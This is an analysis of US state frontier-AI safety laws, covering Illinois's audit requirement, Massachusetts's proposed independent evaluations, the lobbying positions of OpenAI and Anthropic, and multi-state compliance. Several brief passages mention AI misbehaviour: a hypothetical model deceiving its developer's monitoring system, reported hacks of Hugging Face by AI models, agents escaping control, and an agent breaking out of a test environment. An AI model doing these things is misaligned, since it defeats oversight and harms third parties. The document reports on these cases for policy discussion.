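Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The act also doesn't require the developer to change auditors after a certain number of years.

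The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.

The act's text limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. An auditor would check whether the company followed its procedure for identifying incidents, which belongs in the framework, but wouldn't have to check whether the company reported each incident to the state on time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act.

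Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to have its chief safety officer approve the results before release. The company releases four models in a year. The auditor asks for four sets of results and four approvals, and finds that the company released one model two days before the officer approved its results. If the auditor considers this a material deviation, they must describe and explain it in the report and recommend any improvements to the company's procedures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, which might explain why nobody stopped the release.

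The report must also describe the auditor's method, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. Officials can request access to the report, but the act allows redactions in that case too, so they may never see all of it.

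A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, and an unfavorable audit report gives the attorney general evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. The report itself doesn't trigger a fine, but a developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that hides an incident.

### What the audit leaves unchecked

The audit fixes one of two weaknesses that advocates had found in California's SB 53, the lack of outside verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without it, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The paper also objected that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must promise.

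Illinois did not fix the second weakness. Scott Wisor is policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill. He explained in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit, and still release something risky. He wants the next step to be outside evaluation of the models themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the auditors will examine model risks and mitigations, which is closer to what Wisor wants than to what the act requires.

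Vague promises are also hard to audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a sentence of the kind several labs publish: "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a company in breach of that. The audit gives companies a reason to stay vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Still, the auditor has to describe the information it reviewed, so a report on a vague framework should show fairly clearly how little there was to check.

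### A stricter test for federal rules

Illinois has a federal-equivalence clause like those in California and New York, but its emergency agency may accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. If a federal rule required incident reports within 48 hours but did not require audits, New York could accept it, while Illinois would have to refuse it and the developer would continue reporting there under state law.

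The federal audit would have to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. Illinois's own audit doesn't directly cover reports to the state, so on this point the act sets a stricter requirement for a federal standard than for its own audit.

The clause also offers developers more than its counterparts in California and New York do. In those states, following an accepted federal standard replaces only the duty to report incidents. In Illinois, a developer that follows one counts as complying with "this Act", to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) takes this to mean that the federal rules would replace the corresponding state duties. On that reading, a federal audit could replace the Illinois one, and the extra condition prevents a developer from using a weaker federal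 audit to do so.

President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI wouldn't pass the test, because it sets up a voluntary review by government officials rather than an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a later federal framework could pass if it added audits, incident reporting and risk assessments.

### The rival bills and the vote

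SB 315 was a compromise. Senators heard nearly four dozen AI bills in two long hearings in April, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and at first backed very different bills.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, by the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would shield frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The shield covered cases in which AI helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*.

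Anthropic preferred bills that combined frontier safety with child protection. One was HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, by Democratic representative Daniel Didech. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary, it required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and it already included third-party audits of large frontier developers. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also backed SB 3261, a Senate bill that called for similar plans.

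Another bill, SB 3312, was closer to California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced in February, even proposed a public cloud-computing project called ILCompute, much like CalCompute in SB 53. She also sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before switching her support to SB 315. She told Moore that she switched after "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations.

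SB 315 kept the audit and left out the child-protection plans. It contains no liability shield. Nobody can sue under the act itself, but it preserves rights and remedies under other law, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). All five opponents were Republicans, but the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, co-sponsored the bill. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the bill turns practices leading labs already follow voluntarily into a baseline for all of them. OpenAI described the bill as reverse federalism. Crowell & Moring reports that on the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all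 three states' laws.

This support is limited evidence that the law is strong, because a company that already publishes a framework gives up little and gains a rule that binds its competitors. In WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called many of the requirements modest "relative to the scale of the technology involved". The audit is the exception, since neither California nor New York had required either company to undergo one.

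### Can anyone do the audit?

TechNet argued that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), from the Center for American Entrepreneurship, gives the most detailed version of the objection. The center, whose corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon, pointed out that AI compliance auditors have no licensing requirements, certification criteria or widely recognized oversight standards, and expected their audits to be inconsistent and even meaningless. Startup groups weren't united, though. WTTW News counts some startup coalitions among the advocates who called the bill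 only a beginning.

Didech answered that suitable firms already exist, including small specialists and large international accounting firms. He said House legal staff and a working group of legislators had looked into this and were comfortable keeping the audit. Legislators also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the report, added protections for proprietary information, and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the industry's argument weak. It says the delay leaves time to develop methods, the law will create demand for them, and checking compliance is a modest task compared with judging whether a model is safe.

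The last reply is the best one. Even without a settled science of AI risk, an auditor could see that the company in the late-approval example broke its promise. But the objection is right that the audit standard is unsettled. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and there is no agreement yet on what those are for AI safety frameworks. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a two-day lapse is a material deviation, or whether the company has still "substantially complied". Latham & Watkins also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The emergency agency could help by publishing guidance, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes, but the act doesn't require it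 to.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship argued more broadly against state action by quoting Didech, who had told NBC News, "The states shouldn't be doing this." He did say that a federal approach would be best, but according to IAPP, he added in the same interview that the technology was moving so fast that states had "no choice but to step in". Pritzker likewise said at the signing that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation. Both men were describing state law as a hedge against federal inaction. Their support for a federal law that did the same job does not imply support for one that only removed the state laws.

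### Patchwork or national framework

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from SB 315. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden tell clients that it "adds to an emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring tells its clients that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

The patchwork objection is right that differing state laws create paperwork. A developer has to deal with separate authorities in each state and keep track of different deadlines for incident reports and ownership statements. Even specialists make mistakes about the details. Levi and colleagues, for example, compare Illinois with New York's $100 million computing test and its threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, both of which New York had repealed in March. The mistake also makes the laws look less alike than they are.

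Crowell & Moring makes the opposite mistake by listing whistleblower protections among the duties that all three states impose, although New York's law has none. Still, the national reading is closer to the truth on substance. A developer can meet all three states' duties with one program that follows the strictest version of each, as the firm advises. Latham & Watkins expects existing programs to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. The three states have about a fifth of the country's population, but legislators estimate that these states make up around 40 percent of its AI market, according to WTTW News, and no leading developer is likely to give up that much of the market.

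Agreement on this approach extends beyond the three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The term "national framework" still overstates the reach of the three laws, because they cover so few companies. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws don't align the rules for companies that sell hiring software. Each legislature can also amend or repeal its law without asking the others.

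### What the audit does outside Illinois

A developer will probably publish one safety framework for all three states, because the laws require it to cover the same subjects. The Illinois auditor would then check the same document that the developer has to follow in California and New York. If the published audit report shows that the company released a model without the approval it promised, the attorneys general of those two states could use the report as evidence, since breaking the framework also violates their laws. Neither state would have to amend its law to get this evidence.

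The developer would pay for one audit, and most of that cost comes from regulation itself, not from differences between state laws. Matching text keeps the cost down, because one audit would be much less useful to other states if each required a framework on different subjects. The benefit would also shrink if developers redacted the reports heavily, or if other states adopted their own audits with different rules on who may carry them out.

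The shared text probably also made the audit easier to pass. Developers already faced nearly all the other duties in California or New York, so the audit was the main point of contention. Illinois could add one strong requirement to a familiar law instead of defending a new one. A state that copies Illinois instead of California will start with the audit in its draft, and opponents will have to argue for removing it.

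## Massachusetts and the dispute between matching laws and stricter ones

In July 2026, less than three weeks after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter provision in its economic development bill. It would make large frontier developers hire outsiders to assess how dangerous their models are, which no state has required. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the Illinois law but split over the Massachusetts provision. OpenAI wants new state laws to match the existing ones, while Anthropic wants each law to demand more than the last.

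### What the Senate passed

Most of the provision repeats text from other states. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), the version that reached the Senate floor, uses the usual definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports and its whistleblower protections come from California. As New York does, it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle their risks.

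It also covers incidents that the other laws miss. Even if nobody is hurt, Massachusetts would require a report when someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company would find it harder to avoid reporting that an AI agent had broken out of its test environment.

The outside checks come from a floor amendment by Senator Rush, printed as Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). One is a yearly compliance audit, copied almost word for word from Illinois. The other is an independent evaluation, in which an outside body tests how dangerous a model is, regardless of what the developer commits to in its own framework.

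The process starts with a risk report, which a large developer must publish and update at least every 180 days. The report describes the dangerous capabilities of the company's models, the threats it tracks, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It must give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything it has released.

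The developer must engage an outside evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and evaluations must occur at least once every 120 days. The evaluator independently assesses each type of catastrophic risk and whether the models can automate AI research. It also reviews the risk report and states any disagreements with it. The developer must give the evaluator access to its most capable models and to unredacted documents, and must answer relevant questions. The evaluator must publish a public version of its report within 30 days of delivering it, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the audit report.

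Suppose a developer's risk report concludes that a new model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had run the tests it promised. A Massachusetts evaluator could run different tests and publish a finding that the model helps a great deal. The developer could still release the model, and Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development. But the findings could matter in other states whose laws already punish misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

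The developer may pay the evaluator at market rates, but the evaluator can't depend on the developer financially. The evaluator must also certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding and its other recent work for the company. The attorney general would have a year to publish standards for evaluators and to explore licensing them. The amendment also lists pooled funding as an option, which would do more than a certificate to make evaluators independent of the companies they assess.

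### How the interval changed

The 120-day interval appeared late, after two earlier drafts had set 180 days and the Senate's budget committee had removed the evaluations altogether.

| Text | Independent evaluation | Compliance audit | Who counts as a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft, June 2026 | Every 180 days | Yearly | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending |
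| House amendment 166 | Every 180 days | Yearly | Same as the June draft |
| Senate Ways and Means text, July 16 | None; a commission would study the idea | None | Over $500 million in total revenue |
| Senate amendment 471, July 23 | Every 120 days | Yearly | Same as the Ways and Means text |

The House passed its bill without the text in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. In the Senate, a commission would have reported by March 2027 on whether outside audits were feasible, but Rush's amendment removed the commission and required the audits and evaluations directly.

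The Senate dropped some useful parts of the June draft. The research-spending test would have covered developers that spent heavily on research but earned little, which New York stopped covering fully when it switched to a revenue threshold. The draft also would have barred people who had worked on a developer's evaluation from taking a job with that developer for a year.

The amendment needs some corrections. It moves the start of the AI rules from January 2028 to July 2027, but the audits and evaluations would begin in January 2027, six months before the rest of the rules take effect. The penalties are also unclear. The June draft let the attorney general seek a fine when a developer failed to conduct an evaluation. The Ways and Means text removed both the evaluations and that clause, and the amendment restored only the evaluations. A developer that skipped one could argue that no fine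 applied.

Even the intervals differ, with risk reports due every 180 days and evaluations every 120. A developer would probably publish a new risk report every 120 days, or about three times a year, to keep both on the same schedule.

### Where the bill stands

The provision is a small part of a bill that also covers housing, taxes and liquor licenses. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that senators approved the package just after midnight on July 24. The House had passed its own version, which had no frontier AI rules, by 148 to 2 on July 8.

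A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been negotiating since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they still had no agreement in early December. The House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules let the legislature vote on conference bills after its old July 31 deadline. But the session ends on January 5, 2027, and any bill unfinished by then dies.

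Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, is one of the negotiators. He thinks regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026). Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own economic development proposal, would also have to accept them. She is trying to attract AI companies to the state, which gives her a reason to listen to their objections.

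### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI first asked for a different kind of harmonization. In August 2025, before California passed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to accept commitments companies had made elsewhere. A developer would count as complying with California's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, or had signed the European Union's AI code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so under its proposal it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything new.

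California passed its own requirements instead, and OpenAI began asking other states to copy them. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called this strategy reverse federalism in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He wanted large states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He said he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws. He also called governors "incredibly important" to it, and Hochul's rewriting of New York's bill is an example of their influence.

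The privacy comparison is awkward for OpenAI because many of those privacy laws were similar partly because they required little. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, since government oversight would give the public confidence in the technology. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group whose staff have often clashed with the company, said OpenAI had worked to weaken California's law and had weakened New York's by pressing Hochul to align it with California's.

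Lehane set out what the states should hold constant in July 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named these elements:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments for frontier models and public disclosure of the results
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent, objective audits

The audit is a recent addition that the first two states' laws did not include. If Illinois legislators had strictly matched those laws, Massachusetts would have had no audit to copy. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to leave the audit out, and he was pleasantly surprised when the company supported the bill. OpenAI had also supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability that spring. By July, it was treating the audit as part of the common standard.

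Lehane argues for stopping at these elements partly because differing laws are hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers, and use up money that developers could spend on safety. He also considers a common state standard the best route to a national law and then an international one, because Congress could adopt rules that large states already share. He thinks states that add their own ideas would make that harder. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), summarizing a report in The Information, says OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and Finegold on August 18 and 19, asking them to follow Illinois. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "just means confusion," not greater safety.

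Fowler is right that a different law isn't automatically a safer one. A new definition of a frontier model, for example, would have made developers pay lawyers to study it without making anyone safer. But the Massachusetts Senate kept the shared definitions and added a check that the other states lack. Lehane's worry about startups has little to do with the evaluations, since only large frontier developers would need them.

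Lehane raises a better objection when he warns states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews. Federal experts have classified information and can work closely with the companies. Those advantages may be decisive for nuclear and biological weapons, because an evaluator without access to secret research may not know which of a model's answers are dangerous. However, Massachusetts would rely on private evaluators rather than state officials to do the testing, and those evaluators could also work with the federal government. Much of the work on cyberattacks and loss of control needs no secret information. Until Congress requires federal testing, nothing guarantees that the testing will continue or that the public will see the results.

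OpenAI also has commercial reasons to prefer matching laws. Politico describes the laws OpenAI favors as a stable framework that is relatively weak and adds little new liability. OpenAI would be less comfortable with a public report every four months that might contradict its safety claims. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* also lists Google among the bill's opponents.

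### Anthropic's rising standards

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, then the New York and Illinois laws, and now the Massachusetts evaluations. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) compares this strategy to a ratchet, in which each state goes further than the last and raises the standard for the whole industry. The result is similar to a national standard, because a developer that meets the strictest state's law has usually met the others too.

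In support of this approach, Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local policy work, said, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore," according to Tokmakov. A developer that writes its own framework, tests its own models and summarizes its own results controls nearly everything outsiders learn, and the Illinois audit doesn't test whether the developer's procedures are any good. Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports, and it wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard.

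Another argument for letting states try different things is that nobody yet knows how well outside evaluations work, how much they cost or how often a developer needs one. If Massachusetts tried them for two years, other states and Congress would have some evidence, which a fourth copy of the California law would not provide.

The best reply is that states could keep tightening the standard with no obvious place to stop. Massachusetts went from evaluations every 180 days to none and then to every 120 days within about two months, and the next state could choose 60. Evaluators need time to design tests, run them and argue with the developer about the results. The public might learn less from three hurried reports a year than from one thorough report. Developers also have to rebuild their compliance programs each time the standard rises, even if every change is sensible.

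The doubts about whether Illinois can find qualified auditors apply to evaluators too. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers as still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Some evaluators would need funding before they could serve several large developers at once, and the legislature must decide separately whether to provide the money in the Massachusetts plan. These problems are a better reason to phase the requirement in, perhaps starting with one evaluation a year, than to reject it for good.

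States may also decline to pass stricter laws. CSIS found that the strictest proposals for frontier models had won little support while more moderate ones became law. New York even weakened its standard by dropping its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Anthropic wants the ratchet, but states have not reliably raised their standards. Illinois did so because its legislators found one additional duty that both companies could accept. Massachusetts is the first test of whether a state can raise the standard when OpenAI and Google object.

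Anthropic has also changed its position, first endorsing a law based on disclosure and later calling disclosure insufficient. More capable models could reasonably explain the change, but the company could also benefit from stricter laws. It competes partly on its reputation for safety, and public evaluations would let customers compare it with its rivals. Laws that make those rivals pay for similar safety work would remove any cost advantage they get from doing less. Anthropic would face the same evaluations and publicity, though, so supporting these laws also carries some risk for it.

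Both companies' interests extend to elections. Politico reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's law, when he ran for Congress. Tokmakov describes super PAC networks on both sides. Legislators who hear from either company about how best to align state laws know that campaign spending may follow.

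### California after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's view of state law shifted again in the summer of 2026. In July, its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month, the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the request as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert quoted in the article suggested that stricter rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors, and that the request let the company show regulators and investors its commitment to safety after the hack.

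In September, Lehane endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 makes AI models follow federal screening standards against biological threats.

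StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported on September 11 that Newsom had signed the two bills on outside checks, which establish the framework for verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI's endorsement carried little risk, as SB 813 had passed the Assembly by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026).

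These laws help build the profession that mandatory evaluations would need, but they stop well short of the Massachusetts proposal. StateScoop describes organizations that can assess AI models, but developers could choose not to use them. When Newsom asked experts that autumn to consider independent audits, California still did not require them. OpenAI could therefore support the California bills and oppose the Massachusetts provision without contradicting itself. It accepts outside review in principle but objects to a state ordering frequent reviews of the models themselves.

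California may not stay behind for long. In December, Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on the Assure Act, a new proposal that would place outside auditors in the largest companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If California passed it, a legislator who wanted to match California's law would have a much stricter text to copy.

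### Would evaluations delay defensive tools?

OpenAI's most specific complaint about Massachusetts concerns cybersecurity. The company says the reviews would slow the release of models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals attack them, so a delay of a few weeks could do real harm. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

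The amendment doesn't require any release to wait for an evaluation. It ties evaluations to the calendar and the risk reports, not to launches. Suppose an evaluator finishes its work on March 1 and the developer completes a new defensive model on March 10. The developer can release the model that day with the transparency report that California already requires, and the evaluator can examine it in the next round. An unfavorable finding wouldn't require the developer to withdraw the model.

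Evaluations could still delay releases indirectly. About three times a year, engineers would have to answer an evaluator's questions, and they may be the same people who prepare a release. A company might also hold back a model until a favorable report appeared, to avoid bad publicity. These are real drawbacks, but Massachusetts could reduce them without giving up independent evaluation. It could return to 180 days or let developers briefly postpone an evaluation when they have an urgent defensive release.

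The car comparison also makes the Illinois audit look stronger than it is. A state car inspector checks the brakes against a state standard, while an Illinois audit is closer to confirming that a driver followed a maintenance schedule he wrote himself. Frontier models also change far more between inspections than cars do.

### A conflict or a higher standard

None of the Massachusetts duties contradicts a duty in California, New York or Illinois. No other state forbids a developer to hire an evaluator or publish the evaluator's findings. A developer can comply everywhere by commissioning evaluations on the Massachusetts schedule, and the results would be public in all fifty states. The publication rule also lets developers and evaluators redact whatever federal or state law requires them to keep secret.

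The provision would add some repetition, since developers would send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to a fourth office. An auditor that met both states' independence rules could perform the yearly compliance audit for both Illinois and Massachusetts, because the two texts are so similar. The extra work would be modest for a large developer.

The evaluations themselves would cost much more, but that expense comes from the requirement itself rather than from differences between state laws. OpenAI's complaint about inconsistency therefore applies to only a small part of the expense Massachusetts would add. Its doubts about the value and timing of the evaluations are a separate and more substantial argument.

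Evaluations could become expensive for developers if several states set different requirements for them. For example, if California required auditors from its own registry and Massachusetts licensed evaluators by other criteria, a developer might have to pay two firms to run similar tests on the same model. States could avoid this by accepting each other's approved evaluators, which would be easier to agree on before each state had built its own system.

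The federal-equivalence clause in the Massachusetts text covers only incident reports, so a developer whose models had passed a rigorous federal evaluation would still need a separate one for Massachusetts. The negotiators could answer OpenAI's argument for federal testing by extending the clause to federal evaluations that are as independent, frequent and public as the state's. Developers would then avoid paying for the same work twice, and the state requirement would apply again if the federal tests became weaker or stopped.

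## What a frontier developer and a small software firm would have to do

Starting in 2028, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois will all apply in full. A large frontier developer can meet nearly all of their requirements with one set of documents. A 40-person company that sells hiring software makes a far less dangerous product but has a harder job, because the rules for hiring software differ in what triggers them and what they require.

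### The developer's paperwork in 2028

Suppose a privately held developer releases four frontier models in 2028.

| Document | Required by | Does one version serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed yearly | All three states | Yes, with the detail New York requires |
| Transparency report for each new model | All three | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries for Illinois |
| Summary of internal-use risks, every three months | All three | Yes, but it goes to three offices |
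| Report of any critical safety incident | All three | Yes, but it goes to four offices |
| Yearly compliance audit | Illinois | One is enough |
| Ownership statement | New York every two years, Illinois every year | Mostly, but each state also asks for the developer's offices there |
| Notice to safety staff of their right to report dangers | California and Illinois | Yes, if it covers both states' rules |

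California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's SB 315 list the same ten subjects for the framework. They also allow redactions for the same reasons, so the developer doesn't need a different public version for each state.

In a year without incidents, the developer writes or updates one framework, writes four transparency reports and four internal-use summaries, and pays for one audit. It sends each summary to three states, making twelve submissions instead of the four that one state would need. That is eight extra filings a year, or nine in years when New York's ownership statement is due. A company that often raises money may file more, because New York and Illinois both require a new statement after any material change, such as a new investor with a 5 percent stake.

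The internal-use summaries may take the most thought, because the laws give little detail about what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes one list of information on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance that could inform reports in California, New York and the European Union.

Lawyers who advise these companies expect much of the work done to comply with one state's law to carry over to others. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before New York's amendments passed, Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster says she usually builds a baseline that covers 90 percent of a company's obligations under all the laws, then adds what each jurisdiction requires. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper says a developer that complies with California's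 law should be "most of the way there" in New York.

Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland disagrees. He calls the two laws perfect examples of why federal preemption is necessary, and warns of fifty states regulating in fifty "hyper-technical" ways. That could happen, but these two laws are too similar to illustrate it.

Newman's stronger point is that companies constantly have to catch up with new rules. States can also enforce the same wording differently. New York put its law in the charge of the Department of Financial Services, which Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine calls "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country." A framework that satisfies California could still be too vague for New York's officials, and the developer would have to add detail.

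### One incident and three clocks

Suppose that at noon on March 1, 2028, the developer confirms that one of its models deceived the developer's monitoring system during ordinary use, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It then has until noon on March 4 to report to New York and Illinois, and until March 16 to report to California. Sending the same report to every office by noon on March 4 would meet all three deadlines.

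One report can cover everything the three states ask for if it gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

Noon on March 1, when the developer became certain of the incident, may be the wrong starting point. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If its engineers had that much evidence at noon on February 27, the Illinois report was due at noon on March 1, because 2028 is a leap year.

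New York's law includes both starting points, a determination and a reasonable belief, joined by "or". A developer could argue that it may use the later one, but using the earlier would be safer. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define the word.

The developer has to track these differences carefully, but the requirements don't conflict. No state forbids an early report, so the developer can count all three deadlines from when it first has a reasonable belief, though it then gives up the extra twelve days California allows for investigation. Agarwal expects the 72-hour deadline to be difficult to meet, because companies are usually still working out what went wrong. All three laws make this easier by letting developers amend their reports later and by exempting the reports from public-records requests.

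### What the fines add up to

A developer that files no report breaks the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in each state, for a total of $3 million. For a repeat violation, the maximum stays at $1 million in California but rises to $3 million each in New York and Illinois, for a total of $7 million.

$7 million is 1.4 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.04 percent for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

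Changes to California's SB 53 cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis.

Three laws do multiply the penalty. A developer that breaks one promise in its shared framework can be fined in each of the three states, while a national law with the same $1 million maximum would allow only one fine. This is a real cost of separate state laws, but only a company that breaks the rules pays it. One episode could also cost more than $7 million, because it can involve several violations. A company that hid an incident, for example, might have failed to report it, ignored its own framework and misled the public.

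Honest companies have more reason to worry about unclear rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law. New York and Illinois copied this uncertainty when they copied California's text.

### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and most of the problems in its first year came from how little it covered. The state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Assembly analysis helps explain why, as it shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

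California sued OpenAI on November 16 under older, more general laws. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. The suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. A developer that studied only the frontier laws would have missed this legal risk, which would have existed even if SB 53 had never passed.

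Outsiders have tried to hold companies to their published promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then didn't publish them. Whether that would break the law is unsettled, because it isn't clear what counts as violating a framework. But the complaint shows how a public framework is supposed to work, since the group needed a written promise to base it on.

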